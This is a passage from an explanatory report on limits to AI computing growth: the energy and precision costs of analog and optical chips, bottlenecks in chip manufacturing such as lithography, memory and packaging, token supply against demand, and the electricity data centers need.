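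An analog chip can do arithmetic with the same resistors that store the weights, so the weights never move. In a digital chip, moving them takes far more energy than the arithmetic does. *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference* (Murmann, 2021) puts the energy of a 16-bit multiplication and addition at 75 femtojoules (fJ, or 10^-15 joules) in a 28 nm process. Reading a 16-bit number from even a small on-chip memory takes about 2,000 fJ.

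An analog array saves more when a digital chip would reuse each weight less often. A drone running a model only for itself uses each weight once per step, so avoiding the fetch from memory saves a lot. A data center that serves users in large batches has much less to gain, because a digital chip there can use each fetched weight for the whole batch.

### What each bit of precision costs

The voltage on a capacitor is never perfectly steady, because heat jostles the electrons. This thermal noise has a variance of kT/C, where kT is the same quantity as in the Landauer limit and C is the capacitance. To store a number with b bits, a circuit divides its voltage range V into 2^b steps. Rounding to the nearest step gives an error with a variance of V²/(12·4^b). If the noise is to be no larger than this rounding error, then:

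kT/C ≤ V²/(12·4^b), and therefore CV² ≥ 12·kT·4^b

CV² is the energy drawn from the supply to charge the capacitor. Voltage and capacitance no longer appear on the right-hand side, so better manufacturing cannot lower the minimum. In *Analog power modeling*, Svensson and Sundström (2007) derive the same formula from the current needed to drive the capacitor and credit the idea to Vittoz (1990).

Each extra bit of precision in an analog circuit halves the step between signal levels, so the circuit needs four times the energy. The energy used by digital circuits grows much more slowly, rising only with the square of the number of bits even in a simple multiplier.

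| Bits | Minimum analog energy per value at 300 K | Relative to 4 bits | Work in a simple digital multiplier, relative to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3×10^-17 J | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.0×10^-16 J | 16 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 3.3×10^-15 J | 256 | 4 |
| 12 | 8.3×10^-13 J | 65,536 | 9 |
| 16 | 2.1×10^-10 J | 17 million | 16 |

An H100 uses about 3.5×10^-13 joules per 8-bit operation and 7×10^-13 per 16-bit operation, counting the whole chip. The analog minimum is about 100 times lower than the H100's figure at 8 bits and 300 times higher at 16 bits. The comparison is rough because one analog value can carry the sum of many products.

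Real circuits need more energy than the formula gives, especially at low precision. At 4 bits and 1 volt, the noise limit requires a capacitor of 13 attofarads (an attofarad is 10^-18 farads), but the smallest transistor gate in the 0.18-micrometer process that Svensson and Sundström considered had a capacitance of about 900 attofarads. Below 8 bits, the minimum component size therefore determines the energy. At higher precision, the capacitors must match one another closely. In another process, this requirement made the capacitors and their power use 6.4 times larger than noise alone required.

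Some advocates of analog computing overlook how steeply its energy use rises with precision. Dave Fick, chief executive of the analog chip company Mythic, told Communications of the ACM that analog could put "as much as 27 bits of information on a single wire". Distinguishing a value from thermal noise at 27 bits takes at least 0.9 millijoules, so a wire carrying a million such values a second would use 900 watts, more than an H100 uses. Fick may have been counting bits differently.

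Analog computing with light has a similar limit because photons arrive at random. The photon count in a pulse averaging n photons varies by about √n, so distinguishing 2^b brightness levels takes roughly 4^b photons. At the infrared wavelength common in fiber networks, 8 bits of precision takes about 8×10^-15 joules, slightly more than the electrical minimum. Neural networks can work with less energy. According to *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018), larger networks can run on weaker light because the random errors average out over many neurons.

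### The cost of reading the answer

Data is easier to store and send in digital form, so an analog array needs converters at its edges. An analog-to-digital converter measures the current or voltage on each output wire and turns the measurement into bits.

Murmann calculated the energy use of a 1,152-row array in a 28 nm process, using capacitors instead of resistors. With 4-bit numbers, each multiplication and addition takes 3.8 fJ, including about 1 fJ for the converter. With 8-bit numbers, his formulas give nearly 80 fJ, most of it for the converter. Beyond 8 bits, the total exceeds the 200 fJ that digital designs already achieve. He concludes that digital is hard to beat above 6 or 7 bits.

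The converter needs more bits than the numbers being multiplied. When an array averages many unrelated products, the result stays within a small part of the possible range, so the converter has to make finer distinctions. For 4-bit numbers and 1,152 rows, Murmann's formula gives about 9 bits. For the same reason, enlarging the array does not make the converter's energy use per product negligible. Four times as many rows share each conversion, but the signal is half as large, so the converter needs one more bit and four times the energy.

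Rekhi, Zimmer and colleagues (2019) reached a much more pessimistic result in *Analog/Mixed-Signal Hardware Error Modeling for Deep Learning Inference*. They added simulated analog errors to ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and calculated that the hardware would need at least 300 femtojoules (fJ) per multiply-and-add operation to keep the accuracy loss below 0.4%. Most of the team worked at Nvidia, which sells digital chips, but their method is public and their reasoning is sound.

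The two estimates differ by a factor of about 80, mostly because they assume different levels of precision. Rekhi and colleagues' figure corresponds to a 12-bit converter for every eight products. By their error formula, a sum of 1,152 products would need nearly 16 bits, compared with Murmann's 9. Their network also lost 17 percentage points of accuracy with 6-bit weights and 4-bit inputs, even on error-free digital hardware. Developers have since learned to run large models with 4-bit weights, so Murmann's assumption now looks more reasonable.

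Converters are still the main obstacle in recent work. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) found that they dominate an array's energy use, so its design uses more bits only for the parts of a language model that need them. It estimates that a complete system would be 7 to 10 times as efficient as 8-bit digital hardware on linear projections, the multiplications by fixed weights.

### Devices that drift and models that don't fit

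A digital memory cell works as long as its 0s and 1s remain distinguishable, while an analog cell has to keep its exact value. But resistive devices vary from one to the next and change over time. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) examined language models on phase-change and resistive memory. One day after programming, unmodified models had fallen to near-chance accuracy in most settings. With corrections, models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters came within 4 percentage points of their normal accuracy.

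That is progress, because earlier in the year *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) listed analog studies only of language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. But the largest models have far more than 14 billion parameters, and losing up to 4 points of accuracy could cancel much of the benefit of a better model.

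Errors also build up when a model writes one token at a time, since each token depends on all the earlier ones. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes using diffusion language models instead, which revise a whole passage repeatedly and so can correct earlier mistakes. These models tolerated noise better in simulations calibrated with measurements from real silicon. But developers would have to choose a different kind of model to suit the hardware, which makes the remedy awkward.

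An analog chip also needs enough memory cells to hold all of a model's weights. Otherwise it has to load weights from outside, which brings back the data movement that analog computing was supposed to avoid. Murmann gives the area of a resistive memory cell as 53F², where F is half the distance between neighboring wires, and that of an analog cell built from static memory as 290F². If F is 20 nm, half the tightest wire pitch of the 7 nm generation, storing 50 billion 8-bit weights in resistive cells that hold three bits each would take about 3,200 square millimeters, or nearly four of the largest chips a lithography machine can print. Static memory cells that hold one bit each would take about 46,000 square millimeters, or 54 such chips. Neither figure includes the converters.

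Mythic's M1076 chip stores 80 million weights, so a 50-billion-parameter model would need 625 of them.

### Work that does not suit analog

A language model does more than multiply by fixed weights. In the attention step, it compares the current token with earlier ones and converts the resulting scores into proportions with a function called softmax. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) lists softmax and the cache of earlier tokens among the things that fit analog arrays poorly. Training is even harder to do on analog arrays, because it tolerates less noise than running a finished model and constantly rewriting the weights wears out the memory cells.

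The remaining digital work limits the gain for the whole system. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, apply Amdahl's law, under which moving a fraction x of the work to the new hardware yields a gain of at most a factor of 1/(1 − x). If analog arrays took over the part of the work that uses 90% of the energy, and used no energy themselves, total energy use would fall tenfold. If that part used half the energy, the total would only halve.

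Analog arrays are also inflexible, because the designer has to fix an array's size in advance while the matrices in AI models vary in size. A matrix that is too short for the array wastes conversions, and one that is too large has to be split up and reassembled digitally. Murmann cites a small array whose efficiency fell by a factor of about 4.5 once its designers counted access to external buffers.

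### What the demonstrations have achieved

IBM's best-known analog AI chip, which it described in *Nature* in 2023, holds 35 million phase-change memory devices. IBM reported up to 1.2×10^13 operations per joule, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. This is about four times what the H100 is rated for in 8-bit arithmetic, and IBM achieved it with an older 14 nm process. IBM had to spread a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights over five chips.

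Smaller analog designs have much higher reported efficiency. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) cites an analog accelerator that performs the equivalent of 1.28×10^14 8-bit operations per joule, 26 times the 5×10^12 of a digital design also made at 28 nm. But the digital design dates from 2018. Nvidia's Rubin is rated at up to 9.7×10^12 8-bit operations per joule with everything on the chip included, which cuts the analog advantage roughly in half.

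Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Peking University addressed the precision problem in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*. They solved equations of the form Ax = b, where A is a known matrix and x the unknown vector. One analog circuit produced a rough answer, accurate to only about 2.4 bits in a typical example. A second array multiplied that answer by A to find the remaining error, and the first circuit then estimated a correction. Each round added about 3 bits of precision. After ten rounds, the computed inverse of a 16×16 matrix matched the correct one to within about one part in ten million.

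Zuo and colleagues made the multiplication precise by bit-slicing. They cut each number into pieces of a few bits, gave each piece its own array, and combined the results digitally. This largely avoids the factor of 4^b. *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (2026) describes a related scheme for counting pulses, in which three 4-bit analog units pass carries to one another and replace one 12-bit unit. By the noise formula, three 4-bit values take about 22,000 times less energy than one 12-bit value. But splitting a number into digits and carrying between them is how digital computers work, and it multiplies the number of operations. In a three-round example with a 4×4 matrix, Zuo and colleagues needed 288 low-precision array operations to do the work of 48 ordinary multiplications. Any advantage over digital chips has to come from much larger matrices, where each array operation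 replaces more multiplications.

Based on their benchmark, Zuo and colleagues project that their approach "could offer" 1,000 times the throughput of digital processors and 100 times the energy efficiency. The experiment ran on a circuit board and a memory chip controlled by a personal computer, and an article on Peking University's website (2025) says the thousandfold gain depends on "future improvements".

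*Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (2024), from a group at the Jülich research center in Germany, describes analog hardware for attention, the operation that ordinary resistive arrays handle badly. The design stores the cache of earlier tokens in gain cells, which hold each value as charge on a capacitor. Gain cells are quicker to rewrite than resistors, but their charge leaks away, with only 37% left after 5 milliseconds. A different kind of transistor could hold the charge for orders of magnitude longer. Ulmann and colleagues, who include one of the Jülich researchers, report energy savings of up to four orders of magnitude over GPUs and delays up to a hundred times shorter. The comparison covers attention alone, so the saving for a whole language model would be far smaller.

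Optical computers are impressive hardware but have not yet shown an energy advantage over digital chips. In 2025, Lightmatter described in *Nature* a photonic processor that ran standard image and language networks. It performed 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format on about 80 watts, or 8×10^11 operations per joule, while the H100 GPU is rated at 1.4×10^12 in 16-bit arithmetic. Microsoft's analog optical computer, published the same year, combines tiny lights, a modulator and analog electronics in a loop that converges on an answer. Microsoft projects that it will be about a hundred times as efficient as GPUs, but the prototype handled only 256 weights at a time.

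| Design | Precision | Operations per joule | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter, 2025 | 16-bit format | 8×10^11 | Measured processor |
| IBM, 2023 | Analog weights | up to 1.2×10^13 | Measured chip |
| Accelerator cited in *IMC-CLINIC* | Equivalent to 8 bits | 1.3×10^14 | Reported accelerator |
| Murmann's array | 4 bits | 5.3×10^14 | Calculation for the array only |
| Peking University, 2025 | 24 bits | 100 times digital | Projection |
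| Microsoft, 2025 | Analog weights | 100 times GPUs | Projection |

Probabilistic and thermodynamic chips compute with the noise that ordinary chips suppress. A probabilistic bit flips at random between 0 and 1, with odds that the circuit can adjust. In a thermodynamic chip, thermal noise makes voltages fluctuate until they follow a desired probability distribution. Some AI methods, including those that generate images, need large amounts of randomness, which an ordinary chip has to calculate.

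Aifer and colleagues, many of whom work at the thermodynamic chip company Normal Computing, argue that ordinary chips waste energy by forcing their components to behave predictably. They note that simulating the voltages in a single NOT gate can take millions of floating-point operations, although the gate performs only one logical operation. They concede that this comparison is limited, because a circuit that is hard to simulate isn't necessarily useful for other calculations. They also say it is "difficult to say" how much efficiency chips without this constraint could gain, and acknowledge that much work remains in scaling them up.

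### Whether a real number can hold unlimited information

A more radical hope is that analog machines could escape the limits on computation altogether. A real number has infinitely many digits, so an exact voltage could in principle hold an infinite amount of information. In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann showed that a neural network whose weights are exact real numbers can solve problems that no digital computer can.

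No program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But there is a real number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program stops and 0 if it doesn't. A network with that number as a weight could read out the answers by repeatedly doubling it, checking whether the result had passed 1, and subtracting 1 if it had.

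Nobody could set such a weight without already knowing the answers, and noise would make its later digits unreadable anyway. If a voltage is uncertain by one part in a million, only about the first 20 binary digits are meaningful. By the noise formula, reading the 50th digit would take about 6×10^10 joules, or 17 megawatt-hours. Reading the 100th would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in seven million years, whereas a digital memory can store 100 bits using very little energy.

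Olivier Bournez, who wrote the relevant part of Ulmann and colleagues' review, describes the extra power attributed to analog machines as an artifact of "unphysical idealizations". If a machine has to give the same answer despite arbitrarily small disturbances, it can compute exactly what a digital computer can. Analog machines are not inherently weaker either, because equations with rational coefficients are enough to imitate any digital computer.

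Analog machines cannot gain unlimited speed without extra effort either. In theory, rescaling time can make any differential equation run faster, so running time is a poor measure of effort. Theorists instead measure the length of the path that the solution traces. By that measure, analog and digital machines can efficiently solve the same problems. The precision an analog machine has to maintain corresponds to the memory a digital one needs, which is why it matters so much that each extra bit of precision takes four times the resources.

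### How much analog could add to hardware growth

Analog computing looks most promising at low precision, where its arithmetic uses the least energy, and AI is moving into that range with 4-bit numbers. Murmann's figure of 3.8 fJ for two operations is equivalent to 5.3×10^14 operations per joule, 19 to 35 times Rubin's rated efficiency in 4-bit arithmetic. He mentions that arrays using new kinds of memory might one day reach 0.1 fJ per operation, or 10^16 operations per joule. This would be about twice the central estimate of the ceiling for ordinary CMOS chips.

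The comparison with Rubin makes analog look better than it is, because it sets a calculated figure for an array against one for a complete chip. Murmann himself thought that, at least with standard CMOS, even a 5- to 10-fold advantage in a realistic setting would require attention to every part of the design. Five years later, *SMART-AIMC* estimated a similar advantage of 7- to 10-fold.

Skeptics can also point to the record of analog companies. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a blog post, says that most of them have failed or switched to digital logic, while optical computing startups have turned to making data links. Optical components have to be about as large as the wavelength of light, which makes them 10 to 100 times larger than transistors. The post still ranks optics as the most promising alternative, because one component can carry many signals in different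 colors, and it calls computing in memory the "holy grail" for running AI models. Past failures are a good reason to doubt any particular company's schedule, but many came before neural networks created a huge market for imprecise multiplication.

A tenfold gain in efficiency from analog computing would be a major advance. Digital chips would need nine years to improve as much at their usual pace of one doubling every 2.7 years. But the gain would happen only once, and AI computing capacity has been growing tenfold every two and a half years. Further gains would have to come from smaller components, better converters or still fewer bits.

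## How fast chips can be manufactured

A better chip design adds to the world's computing capacity only once factories produce it in volume. A handful of companies do this manufacturing, and nearly every stage of it is short of capacity in late 2026.

### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch the silicon or add material where the pattern allows. The factory, or fab, repeats this dozens of times over several months. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that print with it. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

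Memory makers meanwhile produce stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in their own fabs. Packaging then joins these stacks to the computing dies. In TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the dies and stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon that carries the wires between them. Manufacturers then test the chips and discard the faulty ones.

| Stage | Main suppliers | How long new capacity takes | What limits output |
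|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | About 30% more a year in existing buildings; new site from 2029 | ASML's own production |
| Leading-edge wafers | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Two to three years to build a fab, one to two more to reach full output | Clean rooms and tools |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Years for a new fab | Wafers shared with ordinary memory |
| Packaging | TSMC, Intel, ASE, Amkor | Up to eight months for tools, longer for a new building | Packaging lines |
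| Testing | TSMC and test companies | Up to eight months for tools | Hours of testing per chip |

### Why the slowest stage sets the total

A chip with no package is useless, and so is a package with no memory. Extra capacity at one stage therefore cannot make up for a shortage at another:

chips per month = the smallest of (working dies ÷ dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip), packages, and chips tested

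Suppose a fab devotes 10,000 wafers a month to Nvidia's Rubin. Each Rubin chip uses two computing dies, each nearly the size of a reticle (the largest printable area). About 60 such dies fit on a wafer. If 40 of them work, each wafer yields enough dies for 20 chips, and the fab can supply 200,000 chips a month. At eight memory stacks per chip, that requires 1.6 million stacks a month. If each interposer covers 5.5 reticles, about ten fit on a wafer, so packaging uses another 20,000 wafers a month.

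If the packaging lines can handle only 15,000 wafers a month, output is 150,000 chips, and a quarter of the dies pile up in storage. Doubling the number of logic wafers would add to the stored dies without increasing chip output.

In the example, full output is 2.4 million chips a year. Rubin's rated 8-bit speed is about 8.8 times that of an H100, so this is 21 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as the world had in March 2026. In practice, the same wafers would yield fewer Rubin chips, because every server also needs processors and networking chips, some of which come from the same fabs.

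The same calculation can be done with current packaging figures. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates that TSMC can package just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026. At ten packages per wafer, that is nearly 13 million packages a year. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly 800,000 Google TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter were equivalent to 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s each. Nvidia's Blackwell is about as fast as these TPUs. At 2.5 H100s per package, TSMC could package the equivalent of about 32 million H100s a year.

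Sales data give a similar number. If the world total was 20.2 million in March 2026 and sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, buyers will get about 30 million more over the following year. The close match is partly luck, since more of the smaller packages fit on a wafer and some of the capacity goes to other products. If all the packages held Rubins, the same lines would deliver about 110 million H100-equivalents. A new generation of chips can therefore raise computing output several-fold without new packaging lines.

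### The state of each bottleneck

ASML (2026) expects to have capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, compared with the 44 it shipped in 2025. It plans to increase capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85 machines, and is studying another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. In October it said that even this would not fully meet demand. Some customers already want to order for 2030.

According to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), the planned increases need no new clean rooms. Much larger increases probably would, and the first phase of ASML's new site in Eindhoven is due in 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). Faster machines will help sooner. A model due in early 2027 prints 260 wafers an hour, up from 230. If all 85 machines in 2027 were that model, they would add 47% more printing capacity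 than the 65 machines in 2026. ASML also sells upgrades for machines already in fabs, and these need no extra floor space.

**Leading-edge wafers.** Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 moved to TSMC's 3 nm process (N3) at about the same time. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates TSMC will not be able to fully meet demand for at least two years.

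TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target. It has made an exception for N3, its 3 nm process, as its chief executive C.C. Wei explained in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). New N3 fabs are due to start production in Taiwan in early 2027, in Arizona later that year and in Japan in 2028. Another in Taiwan should follow in the first half of 2028, according to UDN's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026). Until these fabs open, TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs.

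**Packaging and testing.** Estimates of packaging growth vary too much to support a precise forecast. Tom's Hardware puts TSMC's capacity at 227,000 wafers a month in 2027, more than double the 2026 level. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives more than 130,000 in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027, an increase of about half. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) shows capacity doubling in two years, from 130,000 at the end of 2026 to 260,000 at the end of 2028. All of these estimates come from analysts or unnamed industry sources.

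Packaging is easier to expand than wafer production, and customers have alternatives to TSMC. TecnoAndroid reports that Intel's rival packaging technology could handle the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 wafers a month in 2028. But location is a problem, because TSMC still has to fly wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging.

Newer AI chips take longer to test. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long as chips of the H100's generation, and Rubin may take up to seven times as long as those chips. But since a Rubin provides almost nine times as much compute as an H100, its testing time per unit of compute would be slightly shorter than the H100's. Blackwell takes longer to test per unit of compute than either.

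High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, and SemiAnalysis expects the ratio to approach four with the next generation, HBM4. If a memory maker moves 30% of its wafers to HBM, it loses 30% of its ordinary memory output and gains only a third of that amount in HBM. This is how AI demand causes shortages in products that contain no HBM. Business Standard's *After memory, AI drives up chip costs* (2026) reports that higher memory prices have already made phones and laptops more expensive.

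Memory makers' profits show how tight supply is. Samsung, which makes both memory and logic chips, forecast that its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, probably mainly because of memory prices. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, but it benefits if customers believe this, because they will then sign longer contracts at higher prices. High profits also pay for expansion, and ASML expects its equipment sales to memory makers to rise about 75% in 2026. The shortage would therefore last through 2030 only if demand kept exceeding supply despite a large increase in supply, which is possible but far from certain.

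### What a new factory costs

Moore's second law, also called Rock's law after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a new chip factory, or fab, doubles about every four years. A leading-edge fab cost roughly $1 billion in the mid-1990s, and Samsung's 2015 plant cost about $14 billion. In July 2026, TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which it said would probably build "four or more fabs" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), at an average of at most $25 billion each.

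If the price of a fab had doubled every four years from $1 billion, a fab would now cost about $180 billion. The price has actually doubled closer to every six or seven years. The comparison is rough, because fabs differ in size, the Arizona money also covers packaging plants, and none of the prices are adjusted for inflation. Even so, the cost of a fab has risen much more slowly than the law predicts.

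High costs have reduced the number of companies that can compete at the leading edge, but TSMC is not short of money. In mid-2026 it held $110 billion in cash and securities and kept 68% of its revenue after production costs. Its investment budget for the year is $60–64 billion, about 35% of expected revenue. SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that Goldman Sachs and UBS expect it to invest $85 billion and $90 billion, respectively, in 2027.

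### Why chipmakers hesitate

A company deciding whether to build a fab has to predict demand several years ahead. SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying that a fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two to reach full output. An analyst on TSMC's April call put the accounting life of N3 equipment at about five years. A company that orders a fab today therefore needs customers from about 2029 until well into the 2030s. If it buys $20 billion of equipment and depreciates it evenly over five years, it has to cover $4 billion of depreciation a year even if the fab is idle.

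AI developers and cloud companies can change their plans much faster. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), eToro analyst Zavier Wong warns that chipmakers would quickly feel any slowdown among their biggest buyers. TSMC tries to reduce this risk by planning with its customers' customers. It has sent teams to American data centers to check that they are being built and will have electricity.

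SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC invested too cautiously. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly investment did not exceed its previous peak until 2025. The criticism seems fair in hindsight, although a few years of extra profit from new fabs might not have been worth the risk of a glut. TSMC is now building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with its usual four or five. Deputy co-chief operating officer Cliff Hou said that by July the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated.

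### Whether demand is outgrowing supply

Investing in new fabs looks safer if people want more AI output than the chips can deliver. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated how many tokens the world's chips could generate and compared this with several rough measures of demand.

They assumed that Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. For each request, a rack of 72 chips has to process the input and then write the answer. Both steps take arithmetic and data movement, and a well-run rack can do arithmetic for one group of requests while it moves data for another. The total time is therefore whichever is longer. With 8,000 tokens of input, 1,000 tokens of output and B users at once, a GB200 rack needs:

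- 1.5 × B milliseconds for arithmetic
- 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds for moving data

The two are equal at 869 users. With more users, arithmetic limits the rack to 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 a second.

Emberson and Sevilla used 111 benchmark runs to estimate how much slower real racks are, and found that chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. Adjusting for this, and for a technique that drafts several tokens ahead, lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second per rack, or about 20 billion output tokens a second across all 48,000 racks. The total fell to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of AI agents that write code, and to 500 million with 128,000.

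Emberson and Sevilla considered how many tokens software engineers would need if all those who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. About 47% of the world's 30 million engineers use AI daily, and at 1 to 25 million output tokens a day each, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Token use at Google and worldwide has been growing about tenfold a year, while Emberson and Sevilla expect supply to grow 3.4-fold.

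If those rates hold, the ratio of demand to supply will grow 2.9-fold each year. The date of a shortage depends almost entirely on which estimates one combines. With short requests and the lowest demand, supply starts at 100 times demand and remains sufficient for a little over four years. With agent requests of 25,000 tokens and the highest demand, it remains sufficient for about five months. With 128,000-token requests, the highest demand is already eight times supply. Counting the other 60% of the world's chips would delay each of these dates by less than a year.

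The demand figures are the weak part of the analysis. Apple's figure comes from a reported spending allowance of up to $300 a day, which engineers need not use up, and most companies are unlikely to spend like Apple or Meta. The tenfold growth also mixes large and small models, whereas the supply estimate holds the model fixed. Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge most of these problems. They are probably right that demand is growing faster than supply. Anthropic, for example, has had to cut usage quotas at peak hours. But the size of the gap is a guess, and a shortage would ease somewhat as higher prices pushed everyday users toward smaller models.

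### Growth by taking capacity from other products

AI's recent growth has come partly from taking manufacturing capacity from other products. According to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), the company shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025 (counting smaller ones by their area), only 16% more than in 2024. The AI computing capacity sold grew about 2.5-fold a year over the same period. Better chips explain some of the difference, and AI's growing share of the best wafers explains much of the rest.

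SemiAnalysis estimates that AI accounts for just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and will account for 86% in 2027, with most of the increase coming from smartphones' share. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubins (equivalent to 6.1 million H100s) or 1.5 million more Google TPUv7s (equivalent to 3.5 million H100s).

Raising AI's share of TSMC's N3 wafers from 60% to 86% gives AI about 1.4 times as many wafers, even if total N3 output stays the same. Raising it from 86% to 100% gives AI only 1.16 times as many, about two months' growth at the present rate. TSMC can also shift its newer 2 nm wafers from phones to AI, but AI's share of those cannot exceed 100% either.

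The rated 8-bit speed of one large Nvidia die rose 4.4-fold between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, or about 1.45-fold a year. If dies keep improving at that pace, the number of wafers used for AI has to grow about 1.7-fold a year for computing capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year. In 2027, most of that wafer growth could come from diverting wafers from other products, so output of TSMC's 3 nm process (N3) would need to rise by only about 20%. Once AI has nearly all the leading-edge wafers, new fabs have to supply all of the 1.7-fold annual growth. TSMC expects its 2 nm output to more than double in 2027, but from a small base, and ASML plans 30% annual growth in lithography machines.

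AI developers can also temporarily grow faster than the world's total AI compute by increasing their share of it. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, so their share can grow at most three- to fivefold. After that, Epoch AI points out, their growth depends on how fast the whole industry can make chips.

### Which limits money and time can remove

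Paying more can change who gets this year's chips, but it can't increase the number made this year. TSMC is reportedly considering extra charges for customers who want more than their original allocation. With enough money, companies can build clean rooms, packaging lines and memory fabs in two or three years. Expanding ASML's production takes longer, because its suppliers have to expand too. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. Three months later, ASML said it could not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Both may be right if TSMC is among the first to get ASML's machines, in which case smaller chipmakers will have to wait.

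AI's share of wafers cannot exceed 100%, and a 300 mm wafer cannot fit many more than 60 of the largest dies. These limits still leave room for much growth. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers could supply 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. If the world total of H100-equivalents only doubles every year from its March 2026 level, it will pass 320 million in March 2030, and supplying 100 million for training would take less than a third of it. If the total grows 1.5-fold a year, it will reach about 100 million, and training would take all of it.

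## How much electricity data centers can get

A finished chip is useless until its owner can power it. AI data centers already need about as much electricity as a large US state, and developers often wait longer for power than they spend constructing the building.

### How fast power use would have to grow

Chips become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, so power has to grow about 1.92-fold a year for AI computing capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

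Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at full load simultaneously would take about 30 gigawatts (GW), roughly New York State's peak demand. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other losses. Large AI sites typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI. At 70%, 30 GW of capacity uses an average of 21 GW, or 184 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year.

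The world generated 32,402 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 3,700 GW, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). US power plants generated about 4,400 TWh, an average of 500 GW. The dates below assume that output stays at those levels, owners are using all the chips sold, and half of AI's electricity use is in the United States. The last column uses the 40% annual efficiency gain that Epoch AI found for leading AI chips.

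| AI's average power use reaches | Power | If efficiency rises 30% a year | If efficiency rises 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of US output | 50 GW in the US | Mid-2028 | Late 2028 |
| 10% of world output | 370 GW | Mid-2030 | Late 2030 |
| 100% of US output | 500 GW in the US | Late 2031 | Mid-2032 |
| 100% of world output | 3,700 GW | Late 2033 | Late 2034 |

A large error in the starting point makes little difference to the dates. If AI used only half as much power as assumed, each date would be about a year later.

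Nobody expects AI to use all the world's electricity in 2033, so growth in capacity has to slow before then unless efficiency improves much faster. Electricity supply would become a problem earlier, because new power plants also have to supply everyone else. In *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, the International Energy Agency forecasts that world consumption will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027. That adds about 120 GW of average demand a year for all uses. If AI's power use followed the 1.92-fold annual trend, it would need an extra 19 GW in 2026, 72 GW in 2028 and 138 GW in 2029, when its increase alone would exceed what the whole world now adds in a year.

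### What forecasters expect by 2030

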